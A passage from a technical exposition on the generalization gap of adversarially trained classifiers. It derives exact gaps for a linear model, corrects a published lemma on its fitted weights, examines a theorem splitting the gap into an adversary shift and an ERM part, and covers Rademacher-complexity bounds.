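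They also define an "intrinsic" version, calculated by training and testing the model on pure noise, which removes any error from a poor match between the model and f. Minimum-norm regression chooses the coefficient vector with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data exactly. For independent standard Gaussian features and p > n + 1, its gap on pure noise is σ²·[1 + n/(p − n − 1)]. With 100 examples and 110 features, the gap is 12.1σ², equivalent to about 91 degrees of freedom. With 300 features, it is 1.5σ², equivalent to about 50. Once there are more features than examples, adding features makes this model overfit noise less, although the classical count stays at 100. In an illustration by Patil and colleagues with 100 examples and up to 300 features, the model that predicted best had more features than examples but a fairly low random-X count.

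The new measure cannot predict the gap, because it is calculated from the gap. Patil and colleagues suggest estimating the test error on held-out data by cross-validation, subtracting the training error to get the gap, and then solving for d. The result puts the gap on a scale that can be used to compare different kinds of model.

### A linear classifier with a linear loss

Efron's formula is specific to squared error, and an adversary complicates that loss considerably. With a linear loss the calculation stays simple. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, uses the following model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean yμ and standard deviation σ, where μ is positive. The classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, and its loss is

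ℓ(θ, (x, y)) = −y(θ·x)

This loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so unconstrained training would make the weights grow in magnitude forever. The model therefore restricts each weight to between −γ and γ. The loss can be negative, and lower is still better.

Multiplying each input by its label simplifies matters, because every coordinate of y·x has mean μ whichever class the example belongs to. Let u be the average of y·x over the training sample. Each coordinate of u is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. For any θ, the training loss is −θ·u and the test loss is −μ times the sum of the weights. Both are sums over coordinates, so one can study a single coordinate and multiply the result by d. From here on, u and θ stand for one coordinate. Subtracting the expected training loss from the expected test loss gives

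gap per coordinate = E[θ̂·(u − μ)] = Cov(θ̂, u)

As in least squares, the gap is a covariance between the data and what the procedure fits to them.

Ordinary training minimises −θu, so it sets θ̂ = γ·sign(u). This weight has the wrong sign whenever the sample average happens to be negative.

### The gap in adversarial training

Since an ℓ∞ adversary lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, it adds the same penalty to the linear loss of every example. For one coordinate,

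adversarial training loss = −θu + ε|θ|

adversarial test loss = −θμ + ε|θ|

The penalty cancels when we subtract one loss from the other for the same fitted weight, so the gap is still E[θ̂·(u − μ)] whether we measure it in clean or adversarial loss. The adversary affects the gap only by changing the fitted weight.

To find that weight, write θ = t·sign(u) or θ = −t·sign(u), with t between 0 and γ. With the same sign as u, the training loss is t(ε − |u|). With the opposite sign it is t(ε + |u|), which is never below zero. If |u| exceeds ε, the first expression is lowest at t = γ. If |u| is less than ε, both expressions are lowest at t = 0. Adversarial training therefore gives

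θ̂ = γ·sign(u) if |u| > ε, and θ̂ = 0 otherwise

It keeps a coordinate when the sample average is too large for the adversary to cancel, and switches it off when it is not.

The expected value of θ̂·(u − μ) now takes one integral on each side of zero. Let q be the density of u, which is normal with mean μ and variance σ²/n. For any normal density, (u − μ)·q(u) equals −(σ²/n) times the slope of q at u. The steps are:

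1. Integrating (u − μ)·q(u) from ε upwards gives (σ²/n)·q(ε).
2. Integrating it from −∞ up to −ε gives −(σ²/n)·q(−ε).
3. The weight is +γ in the upper region and −γ in the lower one, so both contributions to the gap are positive.

The AT gap per coordinate is therefore γ(σ²/n)·[q(ε) + q(−ε)]. Putting in the normal density and multiplying by the number of coordinates gives

AT gap = dγσ/√(2πn) · [exp(−n(ε − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−n(ε + μ)²/2σ²)]

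Setting ε to zero gives the ERM gap, dγσ·√(2/(πn))·exp(−nμ²/2σ²). Both gaps are positive for every n and every ε, consistent with the sign proof, and shrink as the sample grows.

### When adversarial training raises the gap and when it lowers it

Dividing the first gap by the second gives

AT gap / ERM gap = exp(−nε²/2σ²) · cosh(nεμ/σ²)

where cosh(a) is the average of exp(a) and exp(−a). The first factor is below 1 and the second above it, so the ratio can go either way.

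Suppose μ = σ = 1, n = 10, ε = 0.5 and γ = 1. The AT gap is 0.0361 per coordinate, about 21 times the ERM gap of 0.0017. With 100 coordinates the two gaps are 3.6 and 0.17. Across samples, u has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Ordinary training produces a different weight only if u falls below 0, which happens in about 0.08% of samples. Adversarial training produces a different weight if u falls below 0.5, which happens in 5.7%. The adversarially trained weight therefore depends more on which sample is drawn. Its adversarial training loss averages −0.508 per coordinate and its adversarial test loss −0.472, on either side of the best achievable value of −0.5.

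Now suppose μ = 1, σ = 2, n = 1 and ε = 1. With a single noisy example, u has a standard deviation of 2, and ordinary training gives the weight the wrong sign 31% of the time. Adversarial training sets the weight to zero in 34% of samples, when u is close to zero and gives little information about the true mean. The gap per coordinate is 1.28 for adversarial training and 1.41 for ordinary training, a ratio of 0.91.

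The density of u explains both results. As u crosses 0, the ordinary weight jumps by 2γ. The adversarial weight instead jumps by γ at −ε and by γ at ε. The ratio of the gaps is the average density of u at those two thresholds divided by its density at 0. For a small radius, that average is higher than the density at 0 if the bell curve bends upwards there, and lower if it bends downwards. A bell curve changes from one to the other at one standard deviation from its mean. The crossover therefore comes when μ = σ/√n, or

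n ≈ σ²/μ²

With a small radius, adversarial training lowers the gap when n is below this sample size and raises it when n is above. The crossover comes at a larger n for larger radii. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, it is at n = 4 for a tiny radius and at about 4.9 for ε = 1, so in the latter case adversarial training lowers the gap with up to four examples and raises it with five or more. If ε is 2μ or more, adversarial training lowers the gap at every sample size.

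The gap is largest for radii near μ. At ε = μ, the threshold for switching a coordinate off lies at the centre of the distribution of u, so in large samples training keeps the coordinate with probability close to 1/2. The gap then shrinks only like 1/√n. With μ = σ = γ = 1 and 10,000 examples, it is still 0.004 per coordinate, whereas the ERM gap has a factor of exp(−5000) and is practically zero.

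Real inputs contain both strong and weak features, which the model can represent by giving each coordinate its own μ. Suppose one coordinate has μ = 1 and a hundred others have μ = 0.1, with σ = γ = 1 and n = 100. Ordinary training has a total gap of 4.84, almost all of it from the weak coordinates. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 works much like a feature selection rule here, setting about 98% of the weak weights to zero, and the gap falls to 0.54. Its clean test loss is worse, −1.2 instead of −7.8, because the weak coordinates carried useful information. But under attack its test loss is −0.2, compared with 22.5 for ordinary training.

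Some of these radii are unrealistically large for a single feature. If ε exceeds μ, the adversary can move a typical example past zero, where it looks like a member of the other class. Hayes concedes that "adversarial example" is then a misnomer. This objection is weaker in the mixed case, because a radius of 0.3 is too small to hide the strong feature.

### Correcting the published formula

Hayes is interested in the gap because it affects privacy. An attacker who wants to know whether someone's record was in the training data can check whether the model's loss on that record is unusually low, and a larger gap makes this easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal had earlier found in experiments that adversarially trained models were more vulnerable to this attack. Hayes correctly concludes that adversarial training can either increase or decrease the gap, depending on the radius and the number of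 examples, but derives this from an incorrect formula.

The error lies in the fitted weights. Hayes takes them from a closed form that Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, state as their Lemma 10:

θ̂ = γ·sign(u − ε·sign(u))

If |u| exceeds ε, this agrees with the weight derived above. If |u| is less than ε, the published weight is −γ·sign(u), where the correct weight is zero. Substituting both into the training objective −θu + ε|θ| shows the difference:

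- The published weight gives γ(|u| + ε), which is positive.
- A weight of zero gives 0.

For example, when u = 0.3, ε = 0.5 and γ = 1, the published weight of −1 gives an adversarial training loss of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a weight of +1 and 0 for a weight of 0. The published choice is the worst of all the weights allowed. For large samples and ε above μ, it would reverse nearly every weight and produce a classifier that gets almost everything wrong even without an attack.

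The error in the proof by Chen and colleagues is to replace the penalty ε‖θ‖₁ with ε times the dot product of θ and sign(u). The two are equal only when no weight has the opposite sign to u. But the proof then assigns opposite-sign weights to the coordinates where |u| is below ε, without considering a weight of zero.

The mistake also shows in the resulting gap. Hayes's closed form for the AT gap is

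dγσ·√(2/(πn)) · [exp(−n(ε + μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−n(ε − μ)²/2σ²) − exp(−nμ²/2σ²)]

and Hayes proves that for ε above 2μ it becomes negative once the sample is large enough. A model that minimises the adversarial training loss cannot have a negative expected gap in that loss. Hayes measures the gap in clean loss, but the penalty cancels, so the two gaps are equal here. Hayes takes the negative values at face value and remarks that a difference of either sign could help an attacker.

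The following table compares the two formulas for one coordinate with μ = σ = γ = 1 and n = 10, where the ERM gap is 0.0017.

| Radius ε | Correct AT gap | Published AT gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0361 | 0.0706 |
| 1 | 0.1262 | 0.2506 |
| 1.5 | 0.0361 | 0.0706 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | positive, below 0.0001 |
| 3 | positive, below 0.0001 | −0.0017 |

Hayes also trained linear classifiers on such data by gradient descent and reports that their gaps, averaged over ten runs, closely followed the predicted decline with sample size. This agreement does not make the formula correct, because the minimiser is whichever of the two weights gives the lower value of the objective, and gradient descent may not reach it in 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001.

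A simple relation explains why Hayes's conclusion survives. The published weight always equals twice the correct adversarial weight minus the ordinary one. The gap is linear in the weights, so

published AT gap = 2 × correct AT gap − ERM gap

The published gap therefore exceeds the ERM gap exactly when the correct one does, so every statement about which kind of training has the larger gap still holds, but the size of the AT gap changes. At ε = 0.5, the published formula gives an AT gap about 42 times the ERM gap, but the correct gap is 21 times the ERM gap. At ε = 2μ, the published gap almost vanishes in large samples, while the correct one levels off at half the ERM gap.

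Chen and colleagues use the lemma for a different quantity, the "cross generalization gap", which is the clean test loss of the adversarially trained model minus that of the ordinary model. The correction halves this gap but doesn't change when it grows or shrinks.

The August 2020 revision of their paper still contains the lemma. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) restates it unchanged and builds on it. The correction does change one result there, that for radii somewhat below μ, the clean test loss of the adversarially trained model falls, then rises, then falls again as the sample grows. With μ = 1, σ = 2, ε = 0.9 and γ = 1, the published weights give a clean test loss of −0.31 with one example, −0.24 with ten and −0.38 with a hundred. The correct weights give −0.35, −0.56 and −0.69.

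With the correct weights, this loss never rises as the sample grows for any radius up to μ, because a larger sample makes u more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε. The rise in the middle comes from the wrong formula. For radii above μ, Min and colleagues are right that more data eventually makes the clean test loss worse, but the loss rises towards zero as training sets the coordinates' weights to zero, whereas their formula would make it positive. Their results for other loss functions do not use the lemma.

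## Separating the part of the gap due to the adversary

When an adversarially trained model is tested, the examples are new and the adversary attacks a model that was fitted to other examples. Theorem 3.2 of Bennouna and colleagues separates these two effects. If training ends at a saddle point, a condition explained below, the AT gap equals the gap of ordinary training on perturbed data plus a term called the adversary shift, which is never negative. In the linear model with ten examples and a radius of 0.5, the shift makes up about a fifth of the gap.

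Bennouna and colleagues take the theorem as evidence that adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training. The theorem does not show this, because ordinary training can have a smaller gap on perturbed data than on clean data.

### Adversarial training as a worst case over distributions

In the theorem, the adversary chooses a whole distribution rather than one perturbation for each example, as it did before. Starting from a sample of n examples, each with weight 1/n, it may move each example's weight by up to the radius and may split that weight between several perturbed copies. Bennouna and colleagues define the allowed distributions as those at distance zero from the sample. The distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving probability from one place to another. It is the smallest share of the probability that has to move further than the radius to turn one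 distribution into the other.

Write F(θ, Q) for the average ordinary loss of a model θ under a distribution Q. Then

adversarial training loss of θ = the maximum of F(θ, Q) over all allowed Q

The two sides are equal because splitting an example's weight across perturbations can't produce a higher loss than putting all of it on the worst one. The allowed Q with the highest loss is the worst-case adversary for θ. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, trace this equivalence to work from 2017. They describe the allowed set as a type-∞ Wasserstein ball, which limits the furthest distance any probability moves rather than the average distance.

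An ambiguity set is a set of distributions over which one takes a worst case. Statisticians often use such sets to guard against an unlucky sample, but the one in adversarial training offers little protection against this, because every distribution in it consists of the same n examples, slightly moved. If the sample contains too few badly written 7s, so does every distribution in the set. Bennouna and colleagues point out that rewriting adversarial training as a worst case over this set does nothing by itself to stop it overfitting.

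### The saddle-point assumption

Let A and B be two independent samples, as in the two-sample proof, but let θ̂_A and θ̂_B now be the models that adversarial training fits to them. Let B_B be sample B perturbed by the worst-case adversary against θ̂_B, and let B_A be the same sample perturbed by the worst-case adversary against θ̂_A. The subscript indicates the model under attack.

The assumption is that, for every model θ and every allowed Q,

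F(θ̂_B, Q) ≤ F(θ̂_B, B_B) ≤ F(θ, B_B)

The left-hand inequality holds by definition, since B_B is the worst case for θ̂_B. The right-hand one is an additional restriction. During adversarial training, the perturbations change whenever the model does. Suppose we freeze the perturbed data at the end and look for the model with the lowest ordinary loss on them. At a saddle point, no model has a lower loss on the frozen data than θ̂_B, so θ̂_B is also an ERM solution for them.

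As an example, the loss on one coordinate of the linear classifier is F(θ, Q) = −θm, where m is the mean of y·x under Q. The weight θ lies between −1 and 1, and the adversary can move the sample mean u by up to ε = 0.5.

If u = 0.9, adversarial training sets the weight to 1 and the adversary moves the mean to 0.4. The best weight for frozen data with a mean of 0.4 is still 1, so this is a saddle point.

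If u = 0.3, adversarial training sets the weight to 0. Its loss is then zero on any data, so every allowed distribution is a worst case. Only distributions with a mean of 0 form a saddle point with this weight, because on any other data some nonzero weight would do better. The adversary can reach that mean by moving every example by −0.3, or by moving 80% of the probability mass by −0.5 and the other 20% by +0.5.

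The perturbed mean m is therefore u moved towards 0 by ε, or 0 if |u| is below ε.

### Adding and subtracting one term

As in the two-sample proof, we can measure the test loss of A's model on B and use B's training loss in place of A's. This gives

AT gap = E[F(θ̂_A, B_A)] − E[F(θ̂_B, B_B)]

These two terms differ in both the model and the adversary. The proof inserts a loss that differs from each in only one respect, F(θ̂_A, B_B), which is the loss of A's model on the data perturbed against B's model. Subtracting it and adding it back gives

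AT gap = E[F(θ̂_A, B_A) − F(θ̂_A, B_B)] + E[F(θ̂_A, B_B) − F(θ̂_B, B_B)]

The first expectation is the adversary shift. It can't be negative, because B_A is by definition the perturbed version of sample B that maximises the loss of θ̂_A. The second expectation compares two models on the same perturbed data. At a saddle point, θ̂_B is the ERM solution for B_B, and θ̂_A is the ERM solution for A_A, which is sample A perturbed against θ̂_A. The second expectation is therefore the overfitting gap of ordinary training on perturbed samples, and it is at least zero for the same reason as any other ERM gap.

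Neither the algebra nor the sign of the shift requires a saddle point. We need that assumption only to interpret the second expectation as an ERM gap.

"New data" also has an unusual meaning in that ERM gap. The model fitted to A_A is tested on B_B, a fresh sample perturbed against the model that adversarial training would have produced from that sample. A real attacker would target the model in use, and the shift adds the extra loss this causes.

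In security terms, the adversary shift is the target model's loss under a white-box attack minus its loss under a transfer attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes perturbations against the target itself. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes them against a substitute and applies them to the target. Here, the substitute is a model trained by the same procedure on the test sample. The shift is zero if perturbations computed against the substitute harm the target as much as those computed against the target itself, and large if the two models are weak in different places.

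### The split in the linear model

The previous section found an AT gap of 0.0361 for one coordinate with μ = σ = γ = 1, n = 10 and ε = 0.5. To split it, we only need to know whether each sample mean exceeds 0.5, since training keeps the coordinate if it does and switches it off if it doesn't. (About one sample in a million has a mean below −0.5, which the following table ignores.)

| Mean of A | Mean of B | Probability | Average ERM part | Average shift |
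|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.8894 | 0 | 0 |
| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.0537 | 0.538 | 0 |
| above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0.0537 | 0 | 0.135 |
| below 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0.0032 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, A's model has a weight of 0 and B's has a weight of 1. If B has a mean of 1.1, its adversary moves the mean to 0.6. B's model then has a loss of −0.6 and A's has a loss of 0, so the ERM part is 0.6. The shift is zero because a model with a weight of 0 has the same loss under any attack.

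In the third row the weights are reversed. If B has a mean of 0.3, its own adversary stops at 0, where both models have a loss of 0. But the adversary facing A's model moves the mean the full 0.5, to −0.2, where A's model has a loss of 0.2, all of which is shift.

Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives an ERM part of 0.0289 and a shift of 0.0072, or 80% and 20% of the gap.

There is also a formula. In this model the whole gap is Cov(θ̂, u), the covariance between the fitted weight and the sample mean. The same reasoning applied to the perturbed data gives

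ERM part = Cov(θ̂, m)

adversary shift = Cov(θ̂, u − m)

The difference u − m is how far the adversary moves the mean. The shift is therefore large when the adversary's move varies with the fitted weight from sample to sample. Both covariances go to zero as the sample grows, because u then settles at μ. So the shift, like the ERM part, comes from limited data. It would disappear with unlimited data, although Selvi and colleagues could suggest otherwise when they describe the theorem as separating statistical error from an error caused by the attacks.

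Bennouna and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that ERM has a unique solution. This fails when the perturbed mean is 0, because every weight then has a loss of 0 and ERM could return any of them. The split above holds if ERM returns 0, as adversarial training does. If ERM returned 1, ordinary training on the perturbed data would give a weight of 1 for practically every sample, and its gap would be about a millionth.

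### Comparing with ordinary training on clean data

The theorem implies that the AT gap is at least as large as the ERM gap on perturbed data. To tell whether adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training, we need to compare the AT gap with the ERM gap on clean data, which does not appear in the theorem. We can calculate all three gaps in the linear model.

| Setting | AT gap | ERM gap, perturbed data | Adversary shift | ERM gap, clean data |
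|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, σ = 1, n = 10, ε = 0.5 | 0.0361 | 0.0289 | 0.0072 | 0.0017 |
| μ = 1, σ = 1, n = 10, ε = 2 | 0.00085 | 0.00007 | 0.00078 | 0.0017 |
| μ = 1, σ = 2, n = 1, ε = 1 | 1.28 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.41 |
| One strong and 100 weak coordinates, σ = 1, n = 100, ε = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 4.84 |

In every row the second and third figures add up to the first, as the theorem implies. The AT gap is larger than the clean ERM gap only in the first row. The other three rows are counterexamples to the claim that adversarial training always overfits more.

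Even where adversarial training overfits more, the shift need not be the main reason. In the first row, the gap is 0.0344 larger than with ordinary training on clean data. The shift accounts for 0.0072 of this increase and the perturbed data for the other 0.0272. Perturbation halves the mean, from 1 to about 0.5, but leaves almost all of the sampling noise, so a model fitted to the perturbed data depends much more on the particular sample.

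This is hard to reconcile with how Bennouna and colleagues interpret their result. They attribute robust overfitting to the model adapting too much to the particular perturbations added in training, which they identify with the shift. In the first row, the shift is a minor cause. In the last row, it makes up 85% of the AT gap, but that gap is a ninth of the one from ordinary training, so a large share for the shift does not imply a large gap. The weak coordinates are usually switched off in that row. Occasionally one survives by chance in sample A, and then the adversary facing A's model moves the mean much further than the adversary facing B's model would have.

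Neural networks may also provide counterexamples. Hayes trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, with a perturbation radius of 8/255. On small training sets, ordinary training had a gap at least as large as that of adversarial training. As the training set grew, the gap from ordinary training shrank faster, until adversarial training had the larger gap. The linear model predicts this pattern for small radii. However, these are gaps in clean loss, and a network's gap in adversarial loss could behave differently.

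The theorem also describes only models that have reached the minimum, so it can't show that the test loss rises during training, as it does in robust overfitting.

### When a saddle point exists

For convex problems, the assumption follows from Sion's minimax theorem (1958). The average loss F(θ, Q) is linear in Q, and a mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed, so a saddle point exists if the loss is convex in θ and the parameters come from a closed, bounded convex set. The loss need not be concave in the perturbation, because the adversary can split an example's weight among several perturbations. Logistic regression with bounded weights meets these conditions. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that an equilibrium (a saddle point) exists for a class of linear classifiers. At any such equilibrium, features that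 the adversary can cancel have zero weight, like the coordinates with a small sample mean in the linear model.

Bennouna and colleagues write that the assumption holds for any convex loss, but they leave out the condition on the parameter set, without which the assumption can fail. Suppose the weight in the linear model may only be −1 or +1, as in a network with weights rounded to one bit. With u = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, adversarial training picks +1 and the adversary moves the mean to −0.2. A weight of −1 would be better on those frozen data, so there is no saddle point.

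The theorem's conclusion then fails as well. With only two weights available, the adversary adds the same penalty to both, so adversarial training always selects the same weight as ordinary training. With the numbers from the first row of the table, adversarial training has a gap of 0.0017, while ordinary training on the perturbed data has a gap of about 0.071, 42 times as large. The AT gap is still positive, as the direct proof shows, but it is far below the ERM gap that is supposed to be its lower limit.

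One way to restore the saddle point is to let the classifier randomise. For u = 0.3, a coin toss between −1 and +1 has an expected loss of zero on any data, just like a weight of 0. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves in a much more general setting that when both sides randomise, taking the minimum or the maximum first gives the same value. But adversarial training normally produces one network, not a random choice among several. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove a minimax theorem without randomising, but their classifier can be any measurable function, so the theorem doesn't cover a fixed architecture with a limited number of weights.

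### Whether neural networks come close

Bennouna and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail for neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights. They suggest that it might hold approximately, citing Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*. That paper studies games between two neural networks, such as an image generator and a network that tries to recognise its fakes. Such a game can be convex in the functions the networks compute even when it is not convex in their weights. An average of small networks can be written as one larger network, so the set of functions is nearly convex and an approximate equilibrium exists.

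This is weak support for the saddle point in adversarial training, for several reasons:

- The theorem requires a payoff that is linear in each player's model. Cross-entropy is not linear in the classifier's output.
- The opponent is a distribution that a network generates from a single random number. An adversary who perturbs each training image within a radius is a different kind of player.
- The equilibrium holds only against smaller networks. Their guaranteed size grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, multiplied by the tolerance and a constant. For ten million parameters bounded by 100, a tolerance of 0.01 and a constant of 1, it comes to about eight parameters. The saddle-point assumption needs the inequality for every θ.

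Gidel and colleagues also remark that adversarial training differs in structure from the games they have in mind. It is a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower, because the attacker moves after the classifier is fixed. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), which Bennouna and colleagues cite for the convex case, calls a version for neural networks alone a challenging problem and says the available result is only approximate.

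A simpler argument gives better support when the adversarial training loss is close to zero. If the loss can't be negative, no model can get below zero on the frozen data, so the right-hand inequality of the saddle point fails by at most the adversarial training loss. For a large network that ends training with an adversarial loss of 0.01, the inequality fails by at most 0.01, and the second expectation in the split is at least −0.01. The guarantee is much weaker for the invented classifier, whose training loss is 0.20. Large networks can fit almost any fixed set of labelled images, so retraining on the frozen perturbed data would probably reduce the loss from 0.20 to nearly zero.

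But many networks can reach a low training loss on the same frozen data, and retraining may produce one that behaves quite differently on new data.

### A partial test on image classifiers

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, ran an experiment that is relevant here, though they designed it for another purpose. They trained networks adversarially and saved checkpoints along the way. For each checkpoint, they perturbed the training and test images against the saved network. They then trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images and tested it on the perturbed test images, without perturbing either set again.

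As robust overfitting set in between checkpoints 80 and 120, the new network's test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.6% to 23.89%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On handwritten digits, there was no robust overfitting and the error stayed low. As the penalty on large weights varied, the new network's test error and the adversarially trained network's gap rose and fell together.

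So perturbed images can be much harder to generalise from than clean ones, for which Tian and Mao give an error of about 4% on CIFAR-10. This resembles the first row of the linear model, where most of the extra gap came from the ERM part, but only partly, because the experiment does not isolate that part. The theorem's ERM gap requires B_B, the test images perturbed against a model trained on the test sample. Tian and Mao perturbed both sets against the same network, so they tested on the equivalent of B_A.

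If the saddle point held and the ERM solution were unique, retraining on the frozen images would reproduce the adversarially trained network, and its error on the frozen test images would equal that network's error under attack. Tian and Mao report that the error under attack can reach 44.19%, with almost no error on the training images, whereas the retrained network's error on the frozen test images is 23.89%. The two figures may come from different points in training, but the difference is large enough to suggest that retraining finds a different network. If so, at least one of the theorem's two assumptions fails in practice, and a low training error makes uniqueness more likely to be the one that fails.

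Tian and Mao correctly restate the theorem as a comparison with ordinary training on perturbed data. Selvi and colleagues use it as a reason to protect a model against sampling error and attacks at the same time. Their model is logistic regression, which satisfies the theorem's convexity assumption. Neither paper measures the adversary shift.

Separating the adversary's part of the gap from the rest would take two training runs. We would split the data into halves A and B, train a network adversarially on each, and calculate three losses on B: A's network attacked directly, A's network on the perturbations made for B's network, and B's network attacked directly. The first minus the second estimates the shift due to the adversary, and the second minus the third estimates the rest of the gap. These estimates are meaningful even without a saddle point, because the algebra does not depend on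 one. If the second difference were clearly negative over repeated splits, the saddle-point assumption would be wrong for that network.

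## Bounding the gap by the size of the model class

Outside simple models, nobody can calculate the gap directly because it depends on which model training selects, but an upper limit is easier to find. The gap cannot exceed the expected largest difference between test loss and training loss over all candidate models, and we can bound that quantity without knowing which model training selects. For a linear classifier at the scale of a common image dataset, an attack raises the bound by only about 6%. For deep networks, the proven bounds are far too high to be informative.

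### The symmetrisation bound

As in the two-sample proof, g(θ, z) stands for the ordinary or adversarial loss on one example, and A and B are independent samples with examples a_1, …, a_n and b_1, …, b_n. Training uses only A. Let s_1, …, s_n be random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

(1) gap ≤ E[max over θ of L(θ) − L_A(θ)]

(2) ≤ E[max over θ of L_B(θ) − L_A(θ)]

(3) = E[max over θ of (1/n) Σ s_i (g(θ, b_i) − g(θ, a_i))]

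(4) ≤ 2 · E[max over θ of (1/n) Σ s_i g(θ, a_i)]

Line (1) holds because the fitted model is one of the candidates. Line (2) holds because L(θ) is the average of L_B(θ) over fresh samples, and the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima. In line (3), a sign of −1 swaps a_i with b_i, which does not change the expectation because both come from D. In line (4), we maximise the two sums separately, and both maxima have the same expectation.

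The expectation in line (4) is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It measures how well the best candidate's losses can correlate with random signs. A class with many different loss patterns can match the signs closely, just as it can fit chance patterns in a sample.

In the yes-or-no example with three training examples, the gap was 0.102. The expected largest deviation in line (1) is 0.205, and the Rademacher complexity is 0.25, so the final bound is 0.5. The bound is almost five times the gap, even with only two candidate models.

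There is also a version for a single sample. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, state it for both ordinary and adversarial losses. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2 · complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the last term is 0.018. Because the inequality holds for every candidate at once, it applies even if training has not reached a minimum or a saddle point.

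### Adding the adversary to a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W and a loss that depends only on the margin y(w·x) and changes no faster than the margin, such as the logistic loss. The complexity of the losses is then at most the complexity of the margins, which we can calculate.

Without an adversary, the best w points in the direction of Σ s_i y_i x_i. The random signs make these terms partly cancel, as in a random walk, so the expected length of the sum is at most R√n if no input is longer than R. Dividing by n gives

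clean complexity ≤ WR/√n

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the worst-case margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. The penalty ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every example, so it adds −ε‖w‖₁ times the average of the n signs. The size of that average is at most 1/√n in expectation, and ‖w‖₁ is at most √d·‖w‖₂, where d is the number of input coordinates. Therefore

adversarial complexity ≤ clean complexity + εW√d/√n

Half of the added term would be enough, because the penalty can raise the correlation only when the average sign is negative.

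Yin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: the adversarial complexity is at least the clean complexity, and at least c·εW√d/√n for some constant c. Two short arguments establish this:

- Pair each set of signs with its opposite. If we use the best clean weights w for one and −w for the other, the penalties cancel, and the average is the clean complexity.
- If the average sign is negative, give every weight the size W/√d and choose its sign so that the clean correlation is not negative. If the average sign is positive, set w to zero. On average this gives at least 0.35·εW√d/√n.

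The published proof instead replaces ‖w‖₁ with the same kind of incorrect expression as in Chen and colleagues' lemma. The resulting formula can exceed the true complexity, so it supports the upper bound but not the lower one. The theorem is still correct, as the two arguments show.

The factor √d disappears if the limit applies to ‖w‖₁ instead, because the penalty is then at most εW. Yin and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, and the gap shrank as they strengthened a penalty on ‖w‖₁. They found the same with a four-layer network trained on the full set of digits.

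### A case at the scale of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 pixel values each. If a typical value is about half of full brightness, the length of an image is about 0.5 × √3072, or 28. With W = 1 and ε = 8/255, the two terms are

clean: 28/√50,000 ≈ 0.125

added by the attack: (8/255) × √3072/√50,000 ≈ 0.008

Doubling them gives a bound on the gap of about 0.25 without an attack and 0.27 with one.

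The ratio of the two terms is about 6%, regardless of n and W. It is the radius divided by the typical pixel value, 0.031/0.5. The √d in the added term cancels because the length of an image also grows with √d.

This affects how to read another experiment by Yin and colleagues, who trained on digits at three resolutions and found a larger gap at higher resolution. They halved the pixel values whenever they doubled the width and height, to keep each image's Euclidean length constant. The radius therefore doubled relative to the pixel values. With ordinary enlargement, which leaves pixel values unchanged, the formula gives the same ratio at every resolution.

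An increase of 6% is too small to explain the gap in deep networks. Xiao, Fan and colleagues trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The gap between training and test error was 10.45 percentage points after ordinary training and 58.90 points under attack after adversarial training. A 6% increase would raise the 10.45-point gap to only about 11 points.

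### Bounds for deep networks

For networks, Yin and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the complexity of the true adversarial loss. If the class limits the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector) to r, the complexity is at least a constant times

r · (R/√n + ε√d/√n)

when all inputs have length R. These are the same two terms as for the linear classifier, in the same ratio, so the √d here does not explain the large gaps either.

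An upper bound took longer to find. The usual proofs work through a network layer by layer and assume that fixing the earlier layers also fixes the inputs to the next one. But under attack, those inputs also depend on the later layers. Earlier papers avoided the problem by studying networks with at most two layers or by replacing the adversarial loss with one that is easier to analyse.

Xiao and colleagues solve it by comparing two networks at a single point. Suppose network 1 has the higher adversarial loss on an example, and x* is the perturbed input that achieves it. Network 2's adversarial loss is at least its ordinary loss at x*, so the two adversarial losses differ by at most the difference between the ordinary losses at x*. Networks with similar weights therefore have similar adversarial losses, and a finite grid of weight settings can approximate the whole class. The number of grid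 points needed at each level of accuracy, called the covering number, bounds the complexity.

For l layers of width at most h, the bound under an ℓ2 attack is of the order of

(R + ε) · h√(l log l) · M_1 × … × M_l / √n

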